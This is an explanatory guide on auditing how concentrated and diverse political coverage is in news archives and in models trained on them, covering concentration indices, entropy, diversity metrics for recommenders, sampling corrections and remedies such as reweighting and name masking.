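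In the parliamentary archive, the two leaders' squared shares add up to 0.6² + 0.2² = 0.40. If the other 98 members have equal shares, they add only 0.0004. The effective number is 1 ÷ 0.40, or 2.5, so coverage of the 100 people is as concentrated as if the newspapers had divided it equally between two or three. If only one version of each article is kept, 7,000 mentions remain and the effective number rises to 3.8.

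| | Every copy | One version of each article |
|---|---|---|
| First leader's share | 60% | 42.9% |
| Second leader's share | 20% | 28.6% |
| Other 98 members' share | 20% | 28.6% |
| Sum of squared shares | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Effective number of members | 2.5 | 3.8 |

The effective number depends on how evenly the shares are spread, as well as on how many people or outlets there are. Carragher calculated it for the owners of news websites in 77 countries. Britain has 215 owners in the data and Türkiye has 26, but Britain's effective number is lower (5.3 against 7.4) because the BBC alone has 40 per cent of the traffic.

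Squaring makes large shares dominate the result, so the index barely changes with how mentions are spread among ordinary members. If only 10 of the 98 shared all 2,000 mentions and the other 88 had none, the effective number would still be 2.5. A version based on entropy is more sensitive to small shares. It multiplies each share by its natural logarithm, adds up the results, reverses the sign and raises e to that power. This gives 6.5 when all 98 are covered and 4.1 when only 10 are. The auditor should report both versions, along with the number of members never mentioned.

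The index also depends on how the data are grouped. Grouping news websites by owner raised Carragher's index by a median factor of 1.3, and grouping politicians by party would raise the index for a parliament. Pooling outlets lowers it. If one newspaper wrote only about the first leader and another only about the second, each would have an effective number of 1, but the two together could have an effective number of 2. An average of the separate figures describes what the reader of one newspaper sees.

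If a small party holds 10 of the 100 seats and has 200 of the 10,000 mentions, its share of mentions is 2 per cent and its skew ratio by seats is 0.2. Removing copies raises these figures to 2.9 per cent and 0.29. The party's ten members average 20 mentions each, close to the average of 20.4 for all 98 members outside the top two. Its share is low almost entirely because two leaders in other parties receive heavy coverage, which a comparison with seats alone would not show.

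### Compare what outlets report

Two outlets can mention a political figure equally often but treat that figure differently. No one can list every story that an outlet could have run, so Chen and colleagues compared what different outlets wrote about the same subjects. For each outlet, they collected all the sentences that mentioned a given pair of names, such as Donald Trump and the FBI. They replaced both names with a neutral marker, turned each sentence into a vector and averaged the vectors. If two outlets' averages are far apart, the outlets usually mention the pair in different contexts.

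Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets differed greatly on the pair Trump and the FBI but hardly at all on the pair Joe Biden and Kamala Harris. A classifier using the 20 most frequent pairs predicted the political rating of 41 other outlets with an F1 score of 78 out of 100, compared with 69 for a language model without the special training. Both results suggest that contexts carry political information, but the evidence for the training is weak because it raised the number of outlets classified correctly only from 28 to 31. The method shows that two outlets differ but not which of them, if either, gives the fairer account. It also needs many sentences per pair, which an obscure politician will not have.

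Hoxha and Qirici measure omission with a simpler score, the share of sources that did not cover an event. An event that 35 of the 124 Albanian sources covered scores 0.72. The score counts every source equally, although a site with only one article in the collection inevitably omits almost every event. Comparing outlets of similar size would remove part of this problem.

An audit can also check whether variety exists within each newspaper or only between newspapers. Carragher and Carley divide the entropy of coverage into these two parts. Suppose two equally large newspapers together give half their mentions to each of two parties, so the total entropy is one bit. If each paper covers both parties equally, the whole bit comes from variety within newspapers. If each covers only one party, the whole bit comes from variety between them, and someone who reads a single paper sees none.

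Outlets that share an owner may have similar coverage because they report the same news, not because of the owner's decisions. Carragher and Carley therefore separate the part of an outlet's coverage that only its sister sites predict from the part that unrelated outlets predict equally well. Without this separation, heavier use of Associated Press reports lowered an outlet's apparent independence about three times as much as it did with it. An auditor who finds that two newspapers with the same owner ignore the same small party should check whether unrelated newspapers ignore it too.

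### Compare the model with the corpus

The auditor can now fit the model and repeat the counts. Suppose a clustering model sets aside some articles as outliers, and these contain 1,000 of the archive's 7,000 remaining mentions. Of those 1,000 mentions, 300 are of the first leader, 200 of the second and 500 of other members, including 120 of the small party's members. The party's share falls from 200 of 7,000 mentions (2.9 per cent) to 80 of 6,000 (1.3 per cent). Dividing the new share by the old one, before rounding, gives an amplification ratio of 0.47, so the model has more than halved a share that was already low. The effective number of members falls from 3.8 to 3.4.

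The same comparison works for AI products. Across seven AI systems, Carragher found that citations of news outlets were 1.23 to 2.08 times as concentrated as web traffic to those outlets. Because the baseline is web traffic, these ratios show how the systems differ from readers, not from their training corpora.

*Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020) proposes five measures for news recommendation, two of which suit an audit of political coverage. Alternative Voices is the share of a minority's mentions that the system keeps, divided by the share it keeps for everyone else. The model above kept 80 of the small party's 200 mentions and 5,920 of the other 6,800, which gives 0.40 ÷ 0.87, or 0.46. A value below 1 means that the minority's share of all mentions has fallen. The paper's explanation states the reverse, which contradicts its formula.

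The other measure, Representation, compares two whole distributions. For each group, it multiplies the baseline share by the logarithm of the baseline share divided by the observed share, then adds the results. A perfect match gives 0. Vrijenhoek and colleagues offer three baselines, each from a different theory of democracy: one reflects the actual balance of opinion, one gives every opinion the same share, and one favours opinions that are usually rare. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) similarly finds proportional shares appropriate in some domains and equal shares in others.

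The Representation score does not show whether a group is over- or under-represented. With 10 per cent of seats as the baseline, the small party's 2.9 per cent of mentions gives a score of 0.06, and so would 23 per cent. The score becomes infinite if a group is never mentioned, so programs replace zero with a small number, and the choice of that number can determine the result. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) uses a version that runs from 0 to 1 and notes that neither end is inherently good or bad. An auditor should always print the shares next to such a score.

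Before blaming the model for a difference, the auditor should repeat the experiments described earlier on a small scale:

- **Shuffle the words and retrain,** to see how much of an association the method itself produces.
- **Match the frequencies** of the leader and the backbencher before comparing their vectors.
- **Remove documents,** first a politician's articles and then the same number of random ones, and compare the changes.
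- **Vary the number of topics,** to see whether a small party that one model misses appears in a larger one.

To study who appears with whom, an auditor can use a different kind of shuffling. Carragher and Carley rearranged which outlets covered which events, while keeping the number of events per outlet and the number of outlets per event the same. In a parliamentary archive, the auditor could swap names between articles without changing any member's total or the number of names in any article. A leader who appears in most articles will appear beside almost everyone by chance, so two names suggest a real connection only if they appear together more often than in the shuffled version.

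A second type of model is useful for the removal test. *Topic Modelling of Empirical Text Corpora* compared LDA with principal component analysis, an older method that summarises a table of word counts. When documents were removed, the largest change in the older method was smaller than the smallest change in LDA. LDA's topics were more coherent, however, so the older method is better as a check on LDA than as a replacement for it.

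When the number of topics varies, the auditor has to add up the shares of topics on the same subject. *Peacock* (2014), a paper on large industrial topic models, gives the example of a text that is 60 per cent about one subject and 40 per cent about another. If the model splits the first subject into three identical topics of 20 per cent each, the second subject appears to be the main one. In the same way, a president with three topics could look less prominent than a party with one.

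### Test viewpoints on a hand-labelled sample

The names and outlets in a corpus are a poor measure of the range of opinions in it. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) cautions that a variety of publishers or news categories is not the same as ideological variety. Scores for political variety also have limits. *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026) places articles on a five-point scale from extreme liberal to extreme conservative and calculates the entropy of the shares of articles at each point, scaled so that equal shares give 1. Ten articles split evenly between the two extremes score 0.43, and so do ten split evenly between neutral and slightly liberal, because entropy ignores how far apart the positions are.

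Someone has to read a sample of the articles, because automated labels can be wrong in ways that are hard to see in a summary table. In ten articles from one Albanian site, Hoxha and Qirici's program labelled the coverage of the politician Edi Rama 100 per cent negative, but the average sentiment score was +0.19, where positive numbers mean favourable coverage. The labels and the scores cannot both be right, and someone would have to read the articles to find out which are.

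Finding rare views by random sampling takes many passages. If a view appears in 2 per cent of passages, 400 random passages will contain about eight examples, and finding 50 would take about 2,500. Even with 50 examples, if a classifier finds 70 per cent of them, that figure has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The auditor can find examples with less work by adding passages that mention obscure members or contain words typical of the view. Including these extra passages in the estimate of how common the view is would bias it, unless the auditor weights them to undo the selection.

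The sample can also be used to correct the classifier's totals. Suppose 200 of 10,000 passages express a view, and the classifier finds half of them but wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the other 9,800. It reports 100 + 49 = 149 passages, or 1.49 per cent, when the true figure is 2 per cent. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the reported percentage, then dividing by the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, gives (1.49 − 0.5) ÷ (50 − 0.5) = 0.02, or 2 per cent. This works only if the sample contains enough examples to estimate both rates. For some views in the study of immigration news, the sample contained only one example, so no correction was possible.

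### Match the repair to the cause

If the archive lacks outlets that covered the missing people, the remedy is to add those outlets. Adding text is the only repair that gives a model new information about an obscure politician. But if the new outlets mostly copy the old ones, they add less information than their article count suggests. Pairs of American websites with the same owner shared about 20 times as much information about which events they covered as pairs with randomly assigned owners. Small local outlets also publish more AI-generated text. If the study is meant to describe what most people read, adding dozens of little-read newspapers makes the corpus less accurate.

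If the archive is complete and the press wrote little about a party, the auditor can give articles about it more weight. Counting each of the small party's 200 mentions 3.8 times would raise its share of the parliamentary archive from 2.9 to 10 per cent. But the party's vector would still depend on the same 200 mentions, and any misleading article would count almost four times.

Editors can instead leave the corpus unchanged and set targets for how many of the articles shown to readers mention each political group. Li, Heitz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *D-RDW* with data from the Danish newspaper *Ekstra Bladet*. Their targets for each list of 20 recommended articles were three that mention parties in or supporting the government, three that mention opposition parties, three that mention both, three that mention independent or foreign parties, and eight that mention no party. Standard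 recommenders had an inequality score of about 0.88 for these groups. The new program lowered it to 0.25, the lowest possible under those targets.

That result shows that the program followed its instructions, but it doesn't show that readers got more viewpoints. An article about a foreign party could fill a place an editor had intended for an independent Danish politician. Li and colleagues reported accuracy only for the models' underlying predictions and not for the final lists, so any loss of relevance to readers' interests is unknown. Editors can at least see the targets and dispute them, which is harder with weights inside a training corpus.

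If a classifier reacts to who a politician is instead of what the text describes, the most direct fix is to mask the names. Replacing real politicians with invented ones removed most of the gap between left and right in the sentiment tests. Masking also prevents the model from using names legitimately, such as to recognize that a sentence about "the president's brother" concerns a particular family. It is incomplete as well, because titles and events still identify famous people, while obscure members become anonymous. A model trained only on masked text can't learn a vector for any politician, so masking is suitable for measuring tone but not prominence.

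If a topic model splits large subjects into near-copies or misestimates the size of topics in short texts, the analyst can switch to an asymmetric prior, which tends to merge the copies, as *Peacock* describes. However, if a small party shares most of its vocabulary with a big one, the model may then assign some of the small party's text to the larger topic. Changing the prior also does not correct for articles missing from the archive.

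Any repair that equalises politicians can remove true information about power. In the parliamentary archive, the first leader's 43 per cent share of mentions may partly reflect real influence, and someone training a model to trace who shaped a decision needs that information. Someone looking for every member's position on the budget does not, and may reasonably weight all members equally. It is safest to keep the original corpus, make the adjusted version for one stated purpose and report the results from both.
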